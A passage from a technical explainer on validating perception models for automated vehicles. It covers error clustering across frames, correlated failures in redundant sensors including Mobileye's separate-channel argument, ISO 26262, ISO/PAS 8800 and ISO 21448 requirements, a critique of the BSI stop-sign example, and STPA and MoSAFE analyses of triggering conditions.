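The last figure is 0.005 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.0041, or about one encounter in 245. An engineer who knows only the 1% average cannot distinguish this detector from the one that would never miss a pedestrian ten times in a row.

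The rate also changes with the profile. If triggering encounters become twice as common in winter, the average miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.5% and the probability of missing all ten frames doubles, even though the model is the same.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the ten frames within a triggering encounter as independent attempts. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes for its own estimates that images are strongly correlated until the car has moved about a metre, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, ten frames span about 12.5 m, so under that assumption they provide far fewer than ten independent chances to detect the pedestrian. In the extreme case, where the detector misses either every frame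 of a triggering encounter or none, the share of complete misses rises to 0.49%.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, addresses this gap between frames and encounters. As in STEAM, the hazard comes from a pattern of errors over time. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can cause a wrong estimate of its speed and then a dangerous left turn. The safety case therefore needs a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the dangerous pattern using the frame error rates and can differ between driving conditions. For the detector above, multiplying the average miss rate by itself ten times would be the wrong linking expression.

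The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A complete miss occurs in 0.41% of all encounters, but the rate for the woman in the dark coat is 82%, and it will be the same tomorrow evening. Burton gives an equal distribution of errors across classes of input as an example of a possible requirement, which would rule out such a detector even if its average were acceptable.

### Two sensors with the same weakness

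A second sensor is a safeguard. If each sensor misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames and their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian in 0.01² of frames, or one in 10,000.

To see what happens without independence, let θ be the difficulty of an encounter, meaning the probability that a sensor misses a frame in it. In the example, θ is 0.98 in triggering encounters and about 0.005 in the rest. Suppose both sensors find the same encounters difficult and their errors are otherwise unrelated. They then both miss a frame with probability θ², and the average over all encounters is

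P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, and Var(θ), its variance, measures how much difficulty differs between encounters. Here the sum is about 0.0001 + 0.0047 = 0.0048, which is 48 times the figure for independent sensors. If every encounter were equally difficult, the variance would be zero and the simple multiplication would be right. Over ten frames, the second sensor reduces the share of complete misses only from 0.41% to 0.33%.

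If the sensors find different encounters difficult, the covariance of their difficulties takes the place of the variance:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensors' average miss rates. Suppose the second sensor has its own triggering condition, which is equally rare and never coincides with the dark coat. The covariance is then slightly negative, and both sensors miss in about 0.00008 of frames, a little less than if their misses were independent.

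The benefit of another sensor therefore depends on how well it works in the encounters where the first one fails. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by sensor count alone. Developing systems separately does not guarantee that they have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini, citing Littlewood's 1989 work with Miller on software written in several versions, warn that engineers cannot assume that even diverse programs fail independently.

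### Mobileye's argument for separate channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has based much of its validation strategy on near-independence between channels. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls two channels "one side c-approximate independent" if the probability that both err is at most c times the product of their separate error probabilities. If c is small, two channels that each fail about three times in 100,000 fail together about once in a billion. Testing each channel then takes about 10⁵ examples, compared with about 10⁹ for testing the whole system directly.

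Mobileye gives one channel only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each channel builds its own picture of the surroundings. The more common approach, sensor fusion, combines the measurements into a single picture, which engineers have to validate as a whole. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validation requires hundreds of millions of hours of data for fused sensing and tens of thousands of hours for each separate channel. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) reports that by December 2020 the company was running one test fleet with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

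The comparison works if nothing makes both phones crash, but bad weather can affect both cameras and lidars. The 2017 paper argues that their errors are still likely to be approximately independent if missed objects and false detections are counted separately. In fog, for instance, a camera may miss a car while a lidar reports an object that is not there. Philip Koopman, co-author of *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the argument requires. He said someone would have to demonstrate that independence, according to an article carried by MacSurfer.

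A very small correlation is enough to cause trouble. For two subsystems with the same small failure probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues derive

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If p is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, then p² is about 10⁻⁹. A correlation of just 0.01 adds 3 × 10⁻⁷, which makes joint failures over 300 times as frequent.

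Mobileye still presents the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' probabilities, without the factor c of the 2017 paper. It also adds redundancy within each channel, for example by detecting vehicles through both pattern recognition and triangulation between cameras. Mobileye extends the argument to three subsystems in a newer design, Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary proposes an answer, such as the lane's position. The guardian checks it, and the fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it. For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, Mobileye says the result is equivalent to a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar.

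The vote limits false alarms. If any one of the three sensors could trigger braking, unnecessary braking would become three times as likely, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025). Mobileye states a theorem on its slides that if each subsystem fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². If three sensors each missed 1% of frames independently, a majority vote would miss about 0.03%. If all three shared the triggering condition from the example above, the vote would miss about 0.5%.

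Mobileye's later paper, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), calls a high mean time between failures critical but insufficient, and adds a separate requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk. Independent sensing remains part of the company's design, including for the robotaxi service described in Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

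### How far errors coincide in experiments

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. With the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference.

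The researchers then penalised pairs of networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty on the letter networks brought the correlation below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 even without a penalty. At least one network was right for 97% of the digits, whereas independent errors would have brought that figure close to 100%.

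These were small networks and toy images, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the findings do not transfer directly to cameras, lidars and radars. Real sensors differ much more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated. But the validation argument needs a correlation of roughly 10⁻⁵, so a correlation well below 0.25 could still be far too high. In the most favourable case they consider, two independent subsystems reduce the test data required from 1.5 trillion images to 52 million. A correlation of 0.01 raises the requirement to about 37 billion.

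Proving that the correlation is low enough would take a manufacturer about as much data as testing the whole system directly. If the whole system is allowed to fail with probability p_tol, each of two subsystems is allowed to fail with probability √p_tol, and the correlation must be no larger than about √p_tol. The uncertainty in a correlation measured on N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so reducing it to √p_tol takes on the order of 1/p_tol samples, about the number a direct test needs. Mobileye can validate its channels separately with much less data, but it then has to justify their near-independence by physical reasoning and a search for conditions that affect both.

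*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* identifies two such conditions that are unrelated to weather: software faults that freeze or delay data before fusion, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects. Both can undermine the assumption that sensors degrade independently. Calibration faults are especially hard to detect because each sensor still appears healthy.

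### Duplicates, retries and averages

Many familiar protections against random hardware faults assume that the next attempt or the next unit will behave differently.

| Measure | Against a random hardware fault | Against a shared triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Second identical unit | Takes over, unless both units share a cause such as a power supply | Receives a similar image and makes the same error |
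| Retry | Usually works, because a flipped bit seldom recurs | Fails again while the pedestrian and the light stay the same |
| Averaging several readings | Reduces independent noise by the square root of the number of readings | Leaves a consistent error in place |

The difference grows across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, hardware that meets the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour will produce 0.001 failures on average. A failure in one car is also little help in predicting when the next car will fail. If all those cars use the example detector and each meets one pedestrian that evening, about 400 of them will miss the pedestrian in all ten frames. If rain and winter coats raise the share of triggering encounters from 0.5% to 5%, the number rises to about 4,100.

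The detector's rates are invented and far too high for any real car. The clustering would occur at lower rates too, because every car with the same model has the same weakness and many meet the same weather at once. The advantage of a shared cause is that a single corrected model can remove it from the whole fleet through an update or a recall.

### Errors that are close to random

A moving car never receives exactly the same image twice, so some perception errors behave much like random faults. Light and electronics add noise to the camera's pixels. If a pedestrian's detection score is just below the threshold in one frame, a little noise can lift it above the threshold in the next. In that case, retrying and averaging both help.

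Execution can also vary. Processors that run many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and an overloaded computer may drop a frame. Littlewood and Strigini count timing as part of the input, so by their definition such a failure is still systematic. An engineer who cannot reproduce the timing will find it hard to tell the failure from a random one.

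Some errors occur because the scene is ambiguous. At a long distance, a person and a post may produce the same few pixels, and any model that uses only those pixels must be wrong about one of them. Better training cannot remove this error, so it is irreducible for that camera, but it is not random, because the model will repeat it whenever the same pixels recur. The remedy is a sensor that provides more information.

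Gottschalk and colleagues found a related pattern when they sorted their images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation between errors was 0.99 or higher in the eighth of the images where the networks were most confident, and ranged from 0.23 to 0.45 in the eighth where they were most uncertain. A second network is therefore more useful for checking uncertain images than for catching confident mistakes, though errors on the uncertain images were still far from independent.

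Engineers could measure how much each source contributes by repeating a test while holding different things constant:

- Replaying one recording through the same software isolates variation in execution.
- Recording a staged scene several times, with a parked car and a dummy, adds sensor noise.
- Asking several people to label the same images independently shows which scenes are ambiguous.

Two recordings of each scene are enough to estimate the repeatable share of the variation. If p is the miss rate in each recording, the share is

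(P(missed in both) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose 10,000 staged scenes are each recorded twice, and a detector misses 100 scenes in each set of recordings. It would miss about one scene both times if its errors were purely random, and all 100 if they were fully repeatable. If it misses 48 scenes both times, the repeatable share is a little under one half.

Whether an error is repeatable depends on what counts as the same scene. Deterministic software repeats every error when it is given the same stored image. But if a pedestrian's coat, the light and the background can change between recordings, most errors will look random. The developer and the assessor therefore need to agree beforehand on which conditions stay fixed.

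Even a correct estimate of the repeatable share can be falsely reassuring. The detector in the ten-frame example also has a repeatable share of a little under one half, so most of the variation in its misses is random. But practically all the encounters it misses in all ten frames are triggering encounters.

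## Writing safety requirements for a perception model

The safety requirements for a perception model should define what counts as a miss, because a miss rate means little without that definition. Engineers derive these requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, by Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, summarises the procedure in ISO 26262. For each hazard, engineers set a top-level requirement called a safety goal. They refine it into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the safety goal's ASIL.

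In the missed pedestrian example, the safety goal could be that the car does not hit anyone it could have avoided by braking. To meet that goal, the car has to start braking in time, so the perception model has to report the person early enough. The model's requirement has to be more specific than "detect pedestrians", because no test could show whether a model had met that instruction.

### From an instruction to a requirement

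A testable version needs the criteria that Burton suggests: who counts as a pedestrian, the distance at which the model must detect one, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden, and how many consecutive misses are allowed. It also needs a limit on the position error.

All of these except the definition of a pedestrian depend on one another. In the earlier braking example, which ignored all delays, a car at 50 km/h could miss a pedestrian in 18 consecutive images after she came into view at 40 m and still stop in time. Suppose instead that the planner waits for three detections in a row, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the model may misplace her by 1 m. The model must then first detect her by the time she is about 22 m away, which reduces the number of images it can miss to 13. If a parked van hides her until she is 25 m away, that number falls to two.

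A pedestrian is harder to define, because the definition can't be calculated. Salay and Czarnecki argue that nobody can completely specify the requirement to "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", since nobody can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian. Engineers can completely specify a requirement to detect all obstacles within 10 meters, and could meet it with conventional code and suitable sensors. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a decision gate under which engineers should write conventional code instead of training a model whenever they can specify a safety requirement completely. Detecting every obstacle is enough for a car that only has to avoid them, but not for one that has to choose between two obstacles.

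Where a model is unavoidable, engineers can still write a partial specification. A sufficient condition identifies some inputs that definitely belong to a class. For the class "pedestrian", it might describe a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Such conditions are of limited use because "arm" and "leg" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A necessary condition rules some inputs out, such as anything over eight feet tall. Engineers can also specify changes to an image that should not affect its classification. If F is the classifier and g shifts the image by one pixel or adds snow, the requirement is F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Engineers can test this requirement on unlabelled images.

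A model may need safety requirements even when ISO 26262 assigns it no ASIL. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hands-off driving function that places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. They rate the hazard QM, which means it has no ASIL, partly because the driver remains responsible. Yet someone could be severely injured and the driver might not regain control, so ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. An engineer who looked only at the ASIL would write no safety requirement for the model that recognises the road.

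### Which software methods transfer

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki assessed how well the software methods in ISO 26262 suit machine learning. They counted 83 methods in Part 6 of the 2011 edition, the only edition then in force. The table covers the groups of methods that matter most for a trained model.

| Group of methods | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection and handling | Mostly | Redundancy and range checks work around any component, but plausibility checks need a partial specification |
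| Deriving test cases | Yes, given a partial specification | Engineers can choose boundary values and typical cases without looking inside the model |
| Unit testing | Mostly | Engineers can inject faults by altering weights, but comparing code with its design model makes no sense |
| Structural coverage | Only with substitutes | A network has few branches to count, so researchers count activated neurons instead |
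| Coding guidelines and design principles | Mostly not | Rules on pointers, jumps and variable names concern written code |
| Walk-throughs and inspections | Only if people can interpret the model | Reviewers cannot follow millions of weights |

Most of the failures stem from the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting the model. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the methods remains usable under each obstacle, giving double weight to the methods that ISO highly recommends. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as reviews and static analysis, do. With an interpretable model but no specification, about half of each remain usable.

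A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods apply to it. Better requirements would do little to help people review the model's internals, but they could make nearly all the testing methods usable. This is a strong practical reason to work on the requirements first.

An earlier paper by the same group reached a compatible result with a different count. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and found that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to machine learning at all. They recommended that ISO require the intent of a technique, such as making the software clearer to reviewers, rather than the technique itself.

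The 2018 assessment also found that the ISO 26262 principle of resolving every identified error applies to test failures at any ASIL, a requirement that a trained model can hardly meet. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) adds that monitoring the model in operation does not easily solve this problem. Conventional monitors check fixed rules, but a neural network can be wrong while reporting high confidence.

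### What ISO/PAS 8800 changed

These findings were about ISO 26262 and came before ISO had published anything specific to AI in cars. ISO/PAS 8800 followed six years later and took a different approach from the method tables. ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI has too many applications, and develops too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. For each project, developers must instead build an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

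Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 analyzes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki had done. The free preview gives only the annex's title, so readers without the full text cannot compare its conclusions with theirs. Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. Salay and colleagues warned in 2017 that a network trained end to end, from camera image to steering command, has no stable units, because retraining can rearrange its internal structure.

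Conventional code remains under ISO 26262 even inside an AI system, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes. ISO/PAS 8800 provides a reference life cycle for the rest of the system. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, developers begin the assurance argument and the AI safety requirements together, then prepare the data, develop the model, verify and validate it, and monitor it in use. Developers return to earlier steps whenever a later one reveals a problem.

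The clearest account of the individual requirements is *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an open guide from BSI, the UK's national standards body. It sets out what developers have to do in each phase. They have to trace every refined AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. If the model meets a requirement in only part of its input space, they have to report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system, who can add a sensor or narrow the ODD. The 2018 reading of ISO 26262 provided no such way to handle a known shortfall.

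ISO kept some of the older methods. For test cases, it refers developers to the four techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262: analysing requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. Salay and Czarnecki had judged all four applicable to machine learning.

The larger addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a life cycle for datasets, which runs from requirements and design through implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine properties from which developers derive dataset requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset is incomplete if the car will drive at night but the images show only daytime. It lacks independence if neighbouring frames of one video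 are split between the training and test sets, because the model is then tested on near-copies of scenes it was trained on. Developers also have to link each dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but finds that the existing standards together do not cover all the limitations of neural networks. Werling and colleagues also rightly object that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the model's permitted error rates as given, and the BSI guide shows how much depends on the way engineers derive them.

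### The BSI stop-sign example

Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies the life cycle to a model that finds road signs in camera images. Conventional software first cleans up each image and can reject it if it is too dark or the camera is damaged. The model then draws a box around each sign and assigns it a class. The results go into a database of nearby objects that the car uses to make decisions.

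Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which he gives no figure. With the number of signs the car expects to meet, this yields a permissible probability of missing any single sign. The car sees each sign in many frames, so the designers then decide how many detections it needs and how far away, given its speed and worst-case braking. Three safety requirements result:

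- The model has to detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The reported position has to be within 1.2 m of the true one.

Developers cannot train a model directly against these, so Hawkins converts them into a single score, mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the model finds. Lowering the confidence at which the model reports a sign raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of such areas, commonly over several classes. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, as measured by intersection over union,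 which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The model must reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, three levels of ambient light, obstruction of up to 50% of the sign, and sign damage ranging up to severe.

Five data requirements follow. Hawkins checks them against about 52,000 images from German roads, which contain 43 classes of sign.

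| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| All signs occur on UK roads | Developers remove signs that apply only in Germany |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something obscures part of it | Trained labellers and random checks |
| Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit signs |
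| Samples for each viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

The team sets aside 20% of each class for internal tests and adapts an existing detection network from an autonomous truck. It trains many candidates, keeps those that meet both model requirements, and chooses the one that best balances missed signs against false detections.

People who were not involved in development then assemble a separate verification set, with extra images at the extremes of the ranges and difficult combinations such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. To test the effect of fog, the team adds artificial haze until the score falls below the limit. The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

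### Problems with the data and the haze test

The example is useful because every step can be checked, and some are wrong. Removing German signs leaves only signs that occur in the UK, but does not add the UK signs missing from the German images. The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, so the dataset cannot contain equal numbers of all of them.

The listed conditions also allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Dividing the 52,000 images equally among 43 classes would give each class about 1,200. Some combinations are not viable, and synthetic images can fill gaps, but many combinations would still have little more than one image.

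The haze result lacks a physical unit. If a level of 0.5 removes half the contrast of a sign 80 m away, a driver could still see for about 350 m. This estimate uses the usual formula, in which contrast falls exponentially with distance and 5% is the limit of visibility. Thick fog can reduce visibility to less than 100 m. Unless 0.5 covers the highest fog level on the list, the model has not met its robustness requirement. Hawkins also wants the model to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but reports no human results for comparison. He runs the test with DeepCert, which was designed for image classifiers, so developers would have to justify applying it to a detector that also draws boxes.

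### What the limits permit

The 95% requirement pools frames from all stop signs, so it doesn't limit how misses are clustered. A model can meet it while never detecting one sign in twenty, if it detects the other nineteen in every frame and all twenty appear in equally many frames. If the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, that model will miss ten of them completely. Another model could also reach 95% by missing every sign in about three of the 57 frames it gets on an 80 m approach at 50 km/h, and never cause a problem.

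Slow traffic distorts the figure further. A model that misses a sign in the first 12 of 57 frames and detects it in the rest has a detection rate of 79%. If the car then waits in a queue for 20 seconds with the sign in view, the model detects it in 200 more frames and the rate rises above 95%, even though it detected the sign no earlier in the approach.

The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Read literally, it could allow false detections in up to 99% of frames, or forbid only false detections that the model reports with more than 99% confidence. Hawkins most likely means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign should be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, this still permits a frame with a false detection every ten seconds, or 360 an hour.

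How often the car brakes for a false sign depends on how these errors cluster. Suppose it brakes only after three detections in a row. If the errors were independent, that would happen about once every 28 hours. If they all came from advertising boards that the model mistakes for signs throughout an approach of 57 frames, the car would brake about six times an hour. A model with either error pattern satisfies the requirement, and Hawkins points out that unexpected stops can cause rear-end collisions.

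The combined score has a similar weakness. A model that finds 90% of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90. That is enough to pass at the model level, although the model misses twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. A model that finds every sign but makes one false report for every nine correct ones can reach the same score. The score can also hide poor performance in one condition if developers average results across conditions. For example, a model that scores 0.97 at three fog levels and 0.69 at the fourth averages 0.90.

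A sign's position is the hardest property to infer from the overlap score. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box. For a sign 80 m away, an error of 1.2 m changes the width of the box by only 1.5%, and the overlap remains about 97%. If developers accept an overlap of 50%, a common choice, a box small enough to make the sign appear 113 m away can still pass. For safety, developers need to show that every sign misplaced by more than 1.2 m fails the overlap test, but Hawkins asks them to show the converse, that every box that fails the test breaks the 1.2 m limit.

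Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would repeat many times, so he does not claim that the numbers are ready to use in a car. But each requirement looks reasonable by itself, and a developer could satisfy all of them on paper without noticing what they permit.

### Requirements per encounter and per condition

The analysis started with the probability of missing a single sign, which is the right quantity, but converted it to a rate per frame. Developers can instead set limits for each time the car approaches a sign. Suppose the vehicle-level analysis permits one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car passes 200 signs in that distance. The car may then miss 0.5% of signs. At 50 km/h, it needs about 32 m to stop gently at 3 m/s². A delay of 0.4 seconds and a position error of 1.2 m increase the total to 39 m, so the car should confirm the sign from at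 least 40 m away.

| Subject | BSI example | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 m | Sign confirmed by 40 m in at least 99.5% of approaches |
| False signs | At most 1% of frames, on the likely reading | At most one confirmed false sign per 1,000 miles |
| Position | 1.2 m, converted into box overlap | 1.2 m, measured in metres when the car confirms the sign |
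| Conditions | mAP of 0.90 over the listed ranges | Each limit met separately at every listed level |

These figures are illustrative, and the acceptable number of misses has to come from the hazard's acceptance criterion. Developers can still use mAP to compare candidate models during training, but not as the safety requirement.

Setting the limit separately for each condition also means that the requirement does not depend on an estimate of the operational profile, as long as the listed conditions cover everything the car encounters. If the model misses at most 0.5% of signs in clear weather, at most 0.5% in light fog and so on, its overall miss rate cannot exceed 0.5%, whatever mix of weather the car encounters.

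Abbaspour and colleagues include limits of both kinds in their requirements for the model that recognises whether the car is on a suitable road. The model must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and differ in accuracy by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. The second limit is much stricter than the first. At five classifications a second, the model makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, while the second limit allows one. The limit on differences is looser than it appears, because a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors.

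The stricter version requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than 0.5% of signs, developers need about 600 independent approaches without a miss. Testing each of four fog levels separately takes about 2,400 approaches, and testing all 1,728 combinations would take more than a million. Developers therefore have to decide which combinations need their own limit, and either exclude the others from the ODD or justify treating them together.

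Separate images are also no longer enough, since only a recording of the car's approach to a sign shows whether it would have confirmed the sign in time. The independence that the dataset paper by Abbaspour and colleagues describes then applies to whole approaches. Developers should keep all frames of an approach, and preferably all approaches to the same sign, together in either the training set or the test set, because success on a familiar sign is poor evidence of how the model will handle a new one.

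## Finding the conditions that trigger errors and reducing their effect

Separate limits for fog, rain and darkness are useful only if those are the conditions in which the model fails. Under clause 7 of ISO 21448, engineers therefore look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, they change the function under clause 8 and repeat the analysis. The free preview of ISO's 2021 draft contains only the headings of these clauses, so public accounts of their content are secondary sources.

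*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers can look for triggering conditions by starting either from known weaknesses of the system or from the conditions of the environment it will drive in. Engineers can also work either forward from a cause to its effect on the car or backward from dangerous behaviour to its causes.

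### Working forward from known limits

A forward search starts from what engineers already know about a sensor or model. ISO 21448 includes lessons learnt and external information among the starting points, according to passages quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). For emergency braking, a few lines of the search could look like this:

| Known limit | Triggering condition | Error | Effect on the car |
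|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light washes out the camera image | Low sun behind a pedestrian | Missed pedestrian | No braking |
| Droplets scatter the lidar beam | Fog or spray | Late detection | Late braking |
| Radar echoes can arrive by an indirect route | Metal barrier beside the road | Object in the wrong place | Braking for nothing |
| Few training images of dark clothing | Dark coat at night | Low detection score | No braking |

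*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives more entries of this kind, such as dirt on a radar antenna cover. The search is quick, but Graubohm and colleagues point out that it starts from known triggers and does little to find new ones.

Language models could help compile such a table, though their answers need checking against evidence about the sensor. In one example from the 2025 retrieval study, a standard system fetched general passages of ISO 21448 that were rated irrelevant to the question, yet its answer was rated consistent with them.

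### STPA on a Level 4 car

ISO 21448 suggests methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the backward search. Engineers draw the system as a control structure, with controllers that issue commands, actuators that carry them out and sensors that report back. They then consider how each command could be unsafe by being missing, wrong, too early, too late, too long or too short.

Graubohm and colleagues applied STPA to a Level 4 car, which drives itself within its ODD without relying on a driver as the fallback. They examined one hazard, that the car comes too close to a pedestrian:

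1. They described two dangerous behaviours. The car fails to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
2. They identified 14 unsafe control actions, such as the motion controller giving no brake command, and set aside two that involved human error in remote operation.
3. From the other 12, they derived 103 loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe action comes about and leads to harm. In one, the controller does not brake because the car has misjudged its own motion.
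4. They removed 48 scenarios, mainly because failed control units or communication networks caused them. Those belong to ISO 26262.
5. They linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, naming the functional insufficiency that connects each pair. Low sun, for example, can blind a sensor that is not robust enough, so the car reacts too late to a person ahead.

Some triggers were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggers. If engineers keep a record of these links, they can look up every scenario affected by a later change, such as a new camera that works better in low sun.

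The analysis can only be as complete as its list of dangerous behaviours. Neither behaviour in this example covers a stationary car that moves off while someone is still in front of it, so analysts would not look for the causes in any later step. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in general terms. They also leave open how to check that an STPA is thorough and whether the method scales, a fair concern when a single hazard produces 103 scenarios.

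Zhu and colleagues, who proposed a different search method in 2022, criticised STPA for leading to random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that the analysis is targeted because it looks for causes of specific dangerous behaviour. This is convincing for the steps up to the loss scenarios, but the final step still depends on somebody knowing, for example, that low sun can blind a camera. The study also did not test whether its 18 conditions cause errors in a real system.

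### MoSAFE on automated braking

Engineers can use STPA to show that losing sight of an obstacle is dangerous, but they also need to know how long the loss can safely last. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima use their MoSAFE method to calculate this for a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle.

The car approaches a vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes gently at 1 m/s² to stop 5 m short of it. If the detector loses the vehicle, the car treats the road as clear and accelerates at 1 m/s². Once it detects the vehicle again, it can brake at up to 8 m/s².

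Let v be the car's speed when the detector loses the vehicle, and τ the time until it finds it again. At the start of the gap, the vehicle is v²/2 + 5 metres away. The car travels vτ + τ²/2 during the gap and then needs (v + τ)²/16 to stop, so it just touches the vehicle if

vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

This gives τ = (4/3)√(v² + 5) − v. The shortest dangerous gap is 1.97 seconds, the same as the published figure. The car is therefore most vulnerable to a gap near the end of its approach, when it is moving at about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) and the vehicle ahead is roughly 8 m away. A gap of 1.97 seconds would make the car only touch that vehicle. A crash in the most severe injury class is possible only if the gaps total more than 3.57 seconds.

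At ten frames a second, the car cannot crash for this reason if the detector misses fewer than 19 of the 150 frames in the longest approach. Misses count whether or not they are consecutive, but one continuous gap is the worst case.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then tested the method on a complete driving system in a simulator. The system's tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, kept an object in memory for nine frames after the detector lost it. The calculation predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe with this memory, compared with seven without it.

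Simulations deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the most dangerous moment, with 100 runs for each number. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The calculated limit of 16 missed frames was cautious mainly because the calculation assumed stronger acceleration during the gap than the real software produced. However, 100 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%, so 16 is the safer limit to write into a requirement.

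The limit also narrows the search for triggers. A condition that makes the detector miss two or three frames does not matter for this function, unless it occurs with other conditions that add to the total number of missed frames.

### Combining conditions

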